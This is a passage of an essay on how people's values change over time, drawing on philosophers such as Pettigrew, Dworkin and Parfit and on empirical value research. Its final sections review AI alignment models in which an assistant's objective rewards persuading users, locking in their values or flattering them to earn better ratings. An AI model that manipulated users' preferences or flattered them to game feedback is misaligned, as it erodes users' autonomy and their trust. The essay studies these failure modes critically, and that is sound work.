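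Pettigrew considers several remedies. The simplest is to give every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. But then someone who kept imagining worse tortures would value a lemon ice cream more and more, because each new worst outcome would move it up the scale. Another remedy, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to ask whether Nora would rather be her present self in one situation or her future self in another. This requires her to see the world as a self who may be very unlike her. A third is to look for something she values equally at both ages, such as chocolate ice cream. This fails because how much she values a life with ice cream also depends on the job that goes with it, and she now sees the job differently.

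His own remedy is to compare gaps. At 40, Nora might judge that she values the secure job more than she did at 34, by as much as the gap between the two jobs back then. That gap was 3 points and she rated the secure job at 5, so it now gets an 8. Two such judgements, about different outcomes, are enough to fix both the unit and the zero.

Pettigrew calls this a reasonable thing to ask of people. But to judge how much more she values the job, Nora has to remember how much she used to value it, and consistency bias may make her underestimate the increase. And when she has to choose, at 34, the change hasn't happened yet, so she would have to predict it.

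### Futures that cannot be judged in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices a person can't know beforehand how much she will value the result. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches something that nobody can learn without having it. For example, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room learns what red looks like only when she leaves. For some people, becoming a parent also teaches something they couldn't have learned by looking after friends' children. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes one's values. Parenthood can be both, so a prospective parent may not know what her future self will want or what it will be like to be her.

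Pettigrew treats this as one more thing to be uncertain about. A prospective parent can find out how other people value being parents. In his invented figures, 10% rate it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If she has no reason to think herself unusual, the expected utility is

**0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8**

so if she rates staying childless at 0, she should stay childless.

Paul objects that someone who decides like this is no longer deciding for herself, which would leave her with "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Paul suggests choosing instead based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew replies that this ignores most of what people care about in such choices. He also argues that using other people's reports as evidence about oneself is different from deferring to them. For example, a woman who reads that most parents are happy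 can use this to estimate her own values without adopting theirs.

Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, objects that such estimates aren't knowledge. A 35-year-old man who learns that 0.7% of people die each year doesn't know that his own risk is 0.7%, because the figure for men of his age may be quite different. Pettigrew accepts that a figure taken straight from such a crude statistic is a poor basis for a decision. But he thinks people can form reasonable estimates from statistical evidence without having knowledge, and that reasonable estimates are enough to base decisions on.

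Pettigrew's reply works better for choices like those many others have made. Most people can learn a lot about office jobs from people who have them. The reply works less well when the experience has changed the people reporting on it, since a parent who says having a child was worth it is judging by a parent's values. Her report may accurately predict what a prospective parent will think, but it can't show how much weight that later opinion should get.

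### Advance directives and dementia

The conflict between earlier and later selves is most serious when one of them can no longer argue. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student called "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin then asks us to imagine that Margo had signed an advance directive years before (recounted in Bae 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). In it, she refused everything except palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought such a life would lack what makes life worthwhile. In this scenario, she now has an easily treatable illness.

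Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music or a peanut butter sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form critical ones, so her critical interests are the ones she had before. Respect for her autonomy also supports following the directive, because only the earlier Margo could make a considered decision about her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls this *precedent autonomy*, the authority of a choice someone made earlier in anticipation of her present circumstances.

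The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives priority to the patient as they are now. Not everyone with dementia finds it a bad experience, and Margo plainly doesn't. Many people never write a directive, which suggests that not all of them care as much as Dworkin supposes about controlling the end of their lives. Dresser also thinks the state may have a legitimate interest in protecting the life of someone who is still enjoying it.

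Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* rejects Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Valuing something, in her sense, goes beyond wanting it and involves thinking that it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. People can do this without remembering their life story or being able to plan, and many patients in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's disease still do. Such a patient's present self can have autonomy, not just contentment, so Jaworska argues that carers should find out what she values now and help her act on it. This argument is compatible with Dworkin's answer for patients who have lost the capacity to value, so it may not change the outcome for Margo.

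The general theories give less definite answers in Margo's case than they seemed to. Serving her present wants means treating her. Temporal neutrality favours treatment if what counts is enjoyment, since her pleasant afternoons are as good as anyone's, but it favours the directive if past desires count, because she may have held her view for decades. Weighting selves by their similarity to the present one gives opposite answers depending on when it is applied. When Margo signed the directive, the future patient was so unlike her that the patient's preferences had little weight. Now that she is the patient, the preferences of the woman who signed have little weight for the same reason.

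*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* makes a related argument against the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who bases the directive's authority on the ties that give a person reason to care about her own future. Severe dementia weakens those ties, so if authority depends on them, the paper argues, the earlier Margo has little authority over the later one.

Dworkin's argument doesn't apply to Nora. At 40 she can understand what she wanted at 28, give reasons for wanting something else and take responsibility for the change. If a past self has authority only when the person has lost the capacity to decide, her past self has none.

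Another of Parfit's cases suggests that capacity may not be all that matters. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants. He makes his wife promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to when he is older. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to cancel it. He is as competent as ever, but Parfit thinks she should refuse. Burri's trick of reversing the values casts doubt on this. If the young nobleman had been greedy, and had made his wife promise to block any later gift to the peasants, it would be much less clear that she should keep her promise. People who side with the young socialist may be siding with his cause rather than with his earlier self.

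## Whether earlier and later selves would endorse each other's values

Nora's assistant would have an easier job if her earlier and later selves agreed on how her values should change. In *forward endorsement*, the earlier self approves of the values the later self will hold, or of how she will acquire them. In *backward endorsement*, the later self approves of the change that gave her those values. Nora may have one without the other, because people can hold a value and still wish they had never acquired it.

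| | At 40, she is glad of the change | At 40, she regrets the change |
|---|---|---|
| **At 28, she approves of it** | Nora hopes to care more about her family. She does, and is glad. | Nora hopes to become more ambitious. She does, and wishes she could still enjoy a free weekend. |
| **At 28, she objects to it** | Nora dreads becoming someone who cares about pensions. At 40 she is relieved that she does. | Nora dreads putting safety first. After a burglary she does, and she misses how she used to live. |

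Few people would object to a change in values that both selves welcome, or defend one that both reject. The hard cases are those where only one self approves. If the later self's approval were enough, Nora's fears at 28 wouldn't matter, but if her 28-year-old self had a veto, she could never become someone her younger self didn't want to be.

### Being glad afterwards

People often make choices by asking whether they will be glad later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an everyday example: she stays in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film, because she knows she will be glad the next day. But she would also be glad to have taken a drug that made her ruin her life and enjoy doing it. Harman therefore considers only later preferences that are reasonable and don't rest on misleading evidence. She asks whether they support a principle she calls *Reflection for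 Desires*:

**If you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you will then be no worse at knowing the facts or judging what matters, you should prefer it now.**

Harman argues that even this is false. A 14-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad it exists. Her gladness will be reasonable, yet she should wait, because her life will go much better if she does. Love will give her a reason to prefer having had the child, but she doesn't love the child yet. Harman thinks it makes sense to defer to the beliefs of a future self who knows more, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But reasonable preferences can change with whom we love and what we have become.

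Another of Harman's examples is closer to a change of values. Someone who likes challenging authority considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. She knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would come to value both changes. Harman thinks this prediction gives her no reason to join, but admits that the mistake of treating it as a reason is harder to see here. One explanation is that toughness may really be worth having. If it is, its value is the reason to join, and the recruit's later gladness is only evidence of that value.

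How good the evidence is depends on how often people are glad of changes for the worse:

**odds that the change was good, given gladness = prior odds × P(glad if good) / P(glad if bad)**

Suppose that 90% of people are glad when their values have changed for the better, and 80% are glad when someone has successfully manipulated them. If the two kinds of change are equally common, knowing that a person is glad raises the chance that the change was good only from 50% to 53%. Regret is stronger evidence, because it lowers the chance to 33%. These percentages are invented, but the more effective a manipulator is, the weaker the victim's approval is as evidence that the change was good.

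Misplaced contentment can also arise without a manipulator. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Elster (2016) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is available *adaptive*. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his preferences are a weak justification for keeping them from him. If employers stopped offering Nora work abroad and she then decided that such work was childish, she might be content at 40, but that wouldn't show she had lost nothing.

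### An earlier self's veto

A 28-year-old who could veto changes to her values could block manipulation, but she would also block much of what people call growing up. This is because, as Callard (2018) explains in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, people can endorse only what they already value, so an earlier self cannot approve a value that is new to her.

Callard develops this into a dilemma, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't, it seems to have come to her by accident or through other people, so she hasn't changed herself. Callard mentions an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so his teenage self would have been delighted, but he hadn't learnt to value anything new.

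Callard's solution is *aspiration*, in which someone works towards a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. She takes classes, imitates people who already have the value, and pretends to enjoy things before she does. A person who is proud of not caring about music, because she thinks this makes her unpretentious, could come to love it this way. Callard reverses the usual order of authority between the two selves, because the later self, who understands music, sets the standard for judging whether the earlier self's efforts succeed.

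Callard's account of aspiration explains how a change in values can be a person's own work even if her earlier self couldn't fully endorse it, but not whether the change is good. A cult recruit may also study hard, imitate a mentor and struggle with her doubts, and the self she is trying to become would approve of her. Callard accepts that aspirants give up known goods for something "that may or may not be good".

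A veto works no better for a single momentous choice. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit discusses irrevocable decisions that a person knows will transform her beliefs and desires, such as leaving her country for good. She has to judge the options by her present beliefs and desires, but she can't know what will replace them. If her present self had a veto, she would be deciding by standards she may soon lose.

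Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic with an offer from a foreign university can teach there for a term, then take the family for a year, before deciding. The earlier self can then experience some of the later self's life while she can still refuse it.

Small steps can also take people somewhere they would never have agreed to go. Ullmann-Margalit calls this *drifting*. A drifter knows she is making decisions but doesn't notice that together they amount to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit cites research suggesting that many lawbreakers drift into a life of crime without ever deciding on it. A trial period has a related weakness, because it changes the person judging it. After a year in an office, Nora may like office life partly because the year has made her more cautious. She would learn more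 from the trial if she wrote down beforehand what would count as a reason to leave.

### The nobleman's promise

Parfit's Russian nobleman tried to give his earlier self a veto when he made his wife promise never to let him take back the estates he was giving to the peasants. In the original version of the story, in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), he tells her that his socialist ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist.

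If backward endorsement were enough, she should release him when he asks for the land back in middle age, since he may be content to have lost his ideals. But he asked for the promise to guard against that contentment. If forward endorsement were required, she should refuse, and his younger self would control his property for the rest of his life.

Parfit compares the promise with a smoker's request that a friend never give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But the middle-aged nobleman is of sound mind, and most people believe that such a person can always release others from promises they made to him. Parfit answers that the wife may see her husband as a later self, not as the young man she made the promise to. On this view, the young man no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

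Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning undermines the gift. Parfit holds that one self can't bind another by its promises. The young man therefore had no right to give away land that only his later self would inherit. His wife has also aged by about twenty years, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. If she is still bound because much of her memory and character has survived, then much of her husband's has survived too, and he keeps some right to release her. Beck adds that if losing his ideals was like dying, she is now his widow and has no veto, because the document gives one only to his wife.

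These objections are strong against anyone who treats selves as separate people, but they don't show that the wife should give in. She could accept that she married one man who has changed his mind, and still refuse because she thinks his old ideals were right.

It also matters how the nobleman lost his ideals, and Parfit says little about this. If he had spent years on the estates and learnt from the peasants that the gift would leave them in debt, his wife would have a good reason to release him. She would have a good reason to refuse if years of comfort had made it convenient for him to believe that poor people deserve to be poor. He might be equally clear-headed and content in both cases.

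### Endorsing only the process

Perhaps the earlier self only needs to endorse the process of change. At 28, Nora may not want to become cautious, but she could accept becoming cautious through experience, accurate information and honest argument. She can judge that process by her current values and still leave room for values she can't yet appreciate. She can also reject brainwashing in advance, even if she would be pleased with the result.

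This proposal depends on what makes a process good. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that people decide for themselves what is valuable only if they are disposed to endorse their values on reflection and that reflection is independent. Reflection is not independent when there is *covert influence*, where the real explanation for a person's value would no longer hold if the person knew about it.

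For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. Viewers start to want ice cream and assume they want it for its taste. If they learnt what had happened, they would either reject the desire or find some other reason for it, so the hidden frames would no longer explain it. The fox's preference has a covert explanation too, because he couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. Someone who knows she can't have grapes and deliberately learns to enjoy other food is not under covert influence. Elster calls this *character planning*, and both he and Colburn think it is compatible with autonomy.

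The table applies Colburn's test to several ways Nora might have become cautious, and adds Ullmann-Margalit's question of whether she could have turned back.

| What happened to Nora | Could it still explain her caution if she knew about it? | Could she have turned back? |
|---|---|---|
| She tried an office job for a year, liked having savings and stayed | Yes | Yes |
| She renewed her office contract every year without ever deciding to stop travelling | Yes | Yes, but less easily each year |
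| She could no longer get work abroad, and deliberately learnt to enjoy life at home | Yes | No |
| She could no longer get work abroad, and came to believe that it had always been childish | No | No |
| She believed a salesman's false figures about poverty in old age | No | Perhaps |

Colburn doesn't require people to be aware of everything that shapes their values. Hunger and tiredness give people preferences without deliberate thought, and it would be absurd to say that this threatens their autonomy. The same goes for much of the value change that Bardi and Goodwin call automatic. A migrant who picks up a taste for independence from her new surroundings may not notice it happening, but she could find out and still think that living there had taught her something.

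Colburn proposes the absence of covert influence as a necessary condition for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. It probably isn't, because an employer could openly threaten and exhaust his staff until they cared about nothing but work. A good process would therefore also have to exclude coercion.

However, the earlier self's approval of a process may itself come from a bad process. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband would prefer not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient preferences. She would welcome a course in obedience, but that wouldn't make it a good way to change. One could require her present values to have come from a good process too, but the same requirement would then apply to the values she had before, and so on back to childhood, when nobody chooses how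 their values form.

A good process can also have a terrible result. If Nora became cruel after years of honest reflection, her earlier approval of reflection wouldn't oblige anyone to help her be cruel. She could name in advance a few values she would never accept losing, but this again gives her earlier self a veto, over the values that matter most to her. The nobleman would certainly have named his socialism. Whether other people should respect such a limit depends on whether the value it protects deserves protection, which is a moral judgement that neither self can settle by approving or objecting.

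### How people judge changes in themselves

Researchers could measure how often people's earlier and later selves approve of each other. But none seem to have shown participants in a panel study their old answers to a values questionnaire and asked them whether they had changed for the better. In the available studies, people rate how important values are to them, or answer questions about personality traits or other people.

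The research closest to this question is by Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*. In four studies, they asked 934 people how important various values had been to them in the past, were now and would be in the future. In the first study, 124 British students each rated one pair of opposed categories of values, either self-transcendence and self-enhancement or openness and conservation. The students said that self-transcendence and self-enhancement had both become more important to them, and expected both to keep rising. They saw the same pattern in openness, but no steady trend in conservation.

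People who expect to care more about something may well approve of the change. Foad and colleagues found that the values people expected to hold in future predicted their intentions, even after allowing for their present values, so the ratings may reflect what people hope to become as well as what they expect. But Nora could expect to care more about security and dread it, and nobody asked the students whether they welcomed the changes.

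When Molouki and colleagues asked a question of this kind, people welcomed increases in nearly every value. But it is easy to approve of caring more about almost everything when nobody mentions that caring more about one value may mean caring less about its opposite. To measure forward endorsement, researchers would have to ask, for example, whether people would accept caring less about adventure to care more about security. Foad and colleagues found some sign that older adults recognise such conflicts when they think about their values over time.

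People looking back probably often approve of how their values have changed. In their review of earlier research, Gutral and colleagues report that people tend to believe they have improved. The most widely accepted explanation, they report, is that criticising one's past self makes one's present self look better. Most of that research concerns traits such as politeness, creativity and laziness. In *The illusion of moral decline*, participants also judged that people they had known in both 2005 and 2020 had become morally better over those years (d = 0.30). If people tend to see improvement when they look back at themselves and those they know, their approval of a particular change is weak evidence that it was good. The evidence is weaker still if they have forgotten their old values, because they can't compare them with their new ones.

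People may also approve of a change because they think it revealed who they really were. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two earlier experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about someone who had changed and judged how far the change reflected the person's "true self", their deepest, most essential part. They thought moral improvements reflected the true self more than moral declines did. The effect was large (partial η² of .20 and .22 on two measures), though smaller than in the original experiment.

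Participants judged which changes were for the better by their own values. Liberals saw more of the true self in changes towards liberal views, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones. This effect was much larger than in the original experiment (.35 compared with .04). If people judge themselves in the same way, Nora at 40 will think her caution shows who she always was, and Nora at 28 would have said the same of her love of risk. Each would be applying her values at the time, so we can't decide between them by appealing to the true self. But participants were judging imaginary strangers, and people may see themselves differently.

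This research may also explain why so many people side with the young nobleman. According to the theory behind *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, people regard someone who improves morally as less changed than someone who gets worse, because they assume everyone is good underneath. A reader who admires socialism will therefore feel the young man has disappeared. If a greedy young man had become generous, the same reader might say he had become his true self.

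Researchers could get better evidence from a long-running values panel. They could show members their earlier and recent priorities, explain which values had become more or less important to them, and ask whether they would change back. They should average several surveys for each period, because otherwise people might approve of a change that was only noise. To measure whether earlier selves would endorse later values, researchers could show young adults how people's values typically change and ask which changes they would accept.

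### Would young adults have accepted the typical change?

Until someone asks people whether they would endorse the values of their earlier or later selves, the growth curves from the Dutch panel offer some indirect evidence. The table shows how the Millennials rated each value in 2008, relative to their own averages, and how much the group's average changed by 2020, as estimated from the curves fitted by Leijen and colleagues.

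| Value | Average rating in 2008 | Change by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.60 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Benevolence | 0.57 | +0.2 |
| Self-direction | 0.20 | +0.2 |
| Security | 0.06 | +0.4 |
| Universalism | 0.01 | +0.2 |
| Conformity | −0.03 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Stimulation | −0.38 | −0.6 |
| Achievement | −0.42 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Power | −0.59 | −0.5 |

Values that already mattered to the group mostly rose, and two of the three that mattered least fell. Adding the changes to the 2008 ratings swaps only three pairs of neighbouring values, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders is .95. A young adult with average priorities would later have cared more about friends and family, which she already valued highly, and less about power, which she valued least. Her younger self might well have approved, but this is an inference from the ratings, and someone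 who rates a value low doesn't necessarily want to care about it even less.

The pattern also depends heavily on two values, stimulation and power. The correlation between the 2008 rating and the later change is .66 across all nine values, but only about .2 without those two. Security rose the most, but it started with a middling rating, so its rise fits the pattern only loosely.

The averages can't show whether any particular person would have approved. If individual Millennials' trends followed a bell curve around their group's average, with the same spread as trends in the whole panel, some would have moved against that average. About 10% would have come to value stimulation more, 14% power more, 7% security less and 22% benevolence less. If the four trends were independent, only 56% would have moved in the average direction on all of them. The true spread among Millennials may be wider,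 since they were the least stable generation.

The people with the most reason to object to losing a value may also have lost the most of it. Across the whole panel, people who initially rated a value higher tended to gain less on it afterwards, or to lose more. For stimulation, the correlation between starting level and later trend was about −.3. The average Millennial, who didn't care much for excitement in 2008, could lose some of her interest in it without regret. Nora cared about novelty more than almost anything at 28, so she would probably have lost more of that interest than her friends did, and would have dreaded the loss.

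## How an AI system can serve someone whose preferences change

An assistant built in the usual way could not take account of Nora's dread of losing her love of novelty, because its design has no place for the idea that she might come to want different things. Engineers commonly describe such a system as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function R gives each step a score, and engineers train the system to make the expected total as high as possible:

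**maximise E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …]**

The *static reward assumption* is that R stays the same throughout. Nora's state can change, for example if she moves to Lisbon or runs out of money, but the standard for judging what happens to her can't.

The assumption does little harm when the system only books a flight, but over twelve years it fails in two ways. Nora's preferences change, so a reward function estimated when she was 28 goes out of date. The assistant can also change her preferences itself, by choosing her jobs and what she reads. Estimating the reward function again every year would solve the first problem but not the second. If the assistant had talked her into loving office work, she would sincerely confirm at each update that she loved it.

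### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues proposed a more general model in 2024, the *dynamic reward MDP*. It adds a variable θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The next θ depends on the current one, on the state of the world and on what the system does:

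**P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)**

The system can therefore change the standard that its designers use to judge it. The model doesn't determine which θ should do the judging. For two steps, and leaving out the state of the world, three obvious answers are:

- **initial preferences:** R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁)
- **current preferences:** R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁)
- **final preferences:** R_θ₂(a₀) + R_θ₂(a₁)

Suppose an assistant chooses work for Nora twice, at 28 and at 40. Each time it can find her work abroad, find her an office job, or find her an office job and also send her daily messages designed to make her devoted to it. She starts out adventurous. By 40 she will be cautious, whichever job she has had, unless the messages have made her permanently devoted to the office. She would rate the options like this:

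| | Adventurous Nora | Cautious Nora | Devoted Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work abroad | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Office job | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Office job with persuasion | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The totals for four of the possible plans are:

| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, then abroad | **16** | 11 | 6 |
| Abroad, then office | 11 | **15** | 10 |
| Office, then office | 6 | 10 | 14 |
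| Persuasion both times | 2 | 11 | **20** |

Each objective leads to a different choice when Nora is 40. An AI that serves her initial preferences sends her abroad again, though she no longer wants to go. One that serves her current preferences gives her the office job she wants by then. One that serves her final preferences favours persuasion, because once persuaded she is devoted and gives the whole plan the highest rating, and it gives no weight to her objections at 28.

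Maximising current preferences seems sensible here only because the example is short. With four choices instead of two, work abroad followed by three rounds of persuasion would score 8 + 4 + 10 + 10 = 32, while work abroad followed by three ordinary office jobs would score 8 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 29. Persuasion scores 3 points less than an office job at first, but 3 points more at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for any person with two possible cognitive states. If an irreversible change would make her easier to satisfy in the long run, a system that maximises current preferences will bring it about, provided it plans far enough ahead.

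Each of the three objectives roughly matches a real training method. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use a person's reactions at the time, so they resemble the objective based on current preferences. A developer who learns a reward function and then trains a system to maximise it over a long period relies on the person's initial preferences. When chatbots are trained on human feedback, people usually compare answers after reading them, which is closer to using their final preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since flattery can improve a rating given afterwards.

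Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent an assistant from influencing that person either. If the assistant had first met Nora after someone else had made her devoted to the office, it would work to keep her that way, even if she later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also adapt Parfit's poet into a case where serving the initial preferences changes the person. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, so his assistant encourages him until he becomes a poet. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps pushing because all is going well by his original standard.

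### Eight objectives and no clear winner

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column of this table applies each of them to Nora's two choices.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Plan for Nora | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ("real-time") | Those she has at that step | Abroad, office | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Persuasion twice | Ignores all earlier objections |
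| Initial | Those she has at the start | Abroad twice | Locks old preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the system | Abroad, office | Can't help her improve on how she would have changed anyway |
| Constrained current | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Abroad, office | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Abroad, office | Less capable, and still open to quick forms of influence |
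| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires a moral choice in advance |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | What she would have done anyway | Often permits only doing nothing |

Four objectives give Nora the plan that most people would probably choose for her, but each fails in other cases. A myopic system wouldn't start persuading her, because the messages annoy her at first. But it would show her clickbait, which pleases people immediately and loses their trust later. A short planning horizon therefore prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid the clickbait problem. The objectives that rely on how Nora would have changed without the system work well only if that change would have been good for her. If she had been drifting into a gambling addiction, an assistant that wasn't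 allowed to alter her course could do little to help.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. It rules out any plan that is worse than the system doing nothing, judged by any reward function the person could come to have. From the remaining plans, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. Suppose Nora, left alone, would have worked abroad and then in an office. Adventurous Nora gives those two jobs a total of 11, cautious Nora 10 and devoted Nora 9. Every plan that raises one of these totals lowers another, so the assistant can only give her the same two jobs.

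The rule isn't always so restrictive. If the assistant found a better-paid version of each job, all three Noras might approve. But the rule also requires approval from every version of Nora the system could turn her into. Even a version that only brainwashing could produce would have a veto over what the assistant does for her now, which is hard to justify.

The eight objectives all either risk undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues show this with small invented examples, so they haven't proved that no better objective exists. But the objectives fail in these examples even though the system knows exactly what the person wants in every cognitive state and how her state will change. Real systems would have to estimate all of this, and better estimates alone wouldn't fix the objectives.

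The right objective may also depend on facts that aren't in the ratings. Suppose the third option were treatment for a phobia, unpleasant at first and welcome afterwards. The ratings could be the same as for the persuasive messages, yet many people would approve of this change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their example, in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They suggest letting people's reward functions evaluate changes to those same functions, which their model doesn't allow. Adventurous Nora could then object to becoming devoted to the office, as well as to the messages themselves.

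They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change. Later researchers have mostly built on the model without finding an objective that settles the question. Two papers from July 2026 extend it, one towards whole populations and the other towards rules about how preferences may change.

### An assistant that keeps its user in the past

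Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study an assistant that has no plan to change anyone but slows people's development by reflecting their old values back at them. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represent a user's values as a point, V, the assistant's picture of those values as another point, M, and the values that would suit her current surroundings as a third, E. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the points move like this:

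**M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]**

**V(t + 1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]**

The learning rate, λ, is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. The influence parameter, α, is how strongly the assistant pulls her back toward that picture. (The paper calls it "alignment strength", which is confusing because a well-aligned assistant might have little influence.) The last parameter, w, is how quickly she adapts to her surroundings through her own experience.

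If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, everything eventually moves at that speed, with the user trailing her surroundings and the assistant trailing the user. The assistant closes a share λ of its gap at each step, so it trails her by v/λ and pulls her back by αv/λ. Her own learning has to make up for this pull as well as keep pace with v. She therefore trails her surroundings by

**(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)**

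Without an assistant, she would trail by v/w, so the harm depends on the ratio of influence to learning rate. The table uses the paper's default w of 0.05. The last column shows how long the slowest part of the user's recovery from a sudden change would take to reach 63% completion, calculated from the continuous form of the equations.

| Influence (α) | Learning rate (λ) | Lag compared with no assistant | Recovery time (steps) |
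|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 × | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 × | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 × | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 × | 128 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 26 × | about 570 |

In simulations of users with assistants, Tomašev and colleagues found that recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, a state they call *value lock-in*. It is hard for the user to notice because the gap between her and the assistant, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. A more influential assistant leaves both of them further behind the world but seems to understand her just as well. The researchers call this a *trust trap*, and flattery would make it worse by hiding the remaining gap.

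"Lock-in" suggests more permanence than the basic model implies. In one simulation, strongly influenced users seemed stuck after a sudden change, but the simulation ended 120 steps later, slightly short of the 128 steps the table gives for the default learning rate. The researchers also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually fades. However, the lag never disappears if the surroundings keep changing.

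The paper's main theorem states that more influence always means more error in a steadily changing world. This follows from the model's assumption that the assistant can pull people only towards their past. A real assistant could also tell Nora about jobs she had never considered, which would speed up her adaptation. The model also doesn't reduce the assistant's influence when people use it less, although someone who stopped opening the app would presumably escape most of it. The researchers didn't test any of this on real users.

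They also assume that people should adapt to their surroundings, though they acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that reminded people of their old values might do them good. The proposed remedy of reducing α and raising λ when a user falls behind depends on the same assumption, because the assistant would have to know which values suit the times.

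The model leaves out a drawback of a fast learning rate. The rule for M is the same as the earlier rule for weighing new answers, except that the assistant is assumed to observe the user's values without error. With real answers, a high λ would make the assistant react to every bad month.

### Rules for how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran take the process of change itself as the thing to govern. In *Constructive Alignment*, the system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

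- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much she regrets what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far the system moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
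- *Empowerment* favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

In Nora's case, the persuasive messages would pass the test of reflective endorsement, since devoted Nora has no regrets. Bounded influence would probably rule them out, so one constraint can exclude what another allows. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish the system's actions from its interface, which designers control. A company couldn't blame its algorithm if the way its app presents choices changed its users.

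Bounded influence is hard to put into a formula. Kanwal and Tran measure it as the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and those under some baseline. Suppose an assistant were equally likely to make Nora far more cautious or far more adventurous. Her expected preferences would not move, so the measured influence would be zero, even though the assistant was certain to change her. Comparing whole distributions of possible preferences would correct this. The proposed limit on the speed of change has a similar flaw, because it caps only her distance from the baseline at each moment and would allow a sudden jump that stays under the cap.

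A more basic objection is that the size of an influence is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. A good teacher may change someone's values more than a manipulative advert does. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline has to depend on the setting, and suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. They also concede that leaving people alone is a bad baseline for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Designers would therefore still face the moral choice that the eight objectives couldn't avoid, but they would at least have to state it openly when they set the baseline and the limits. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and leave the limits for others to set.

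### Looking beyond preferences

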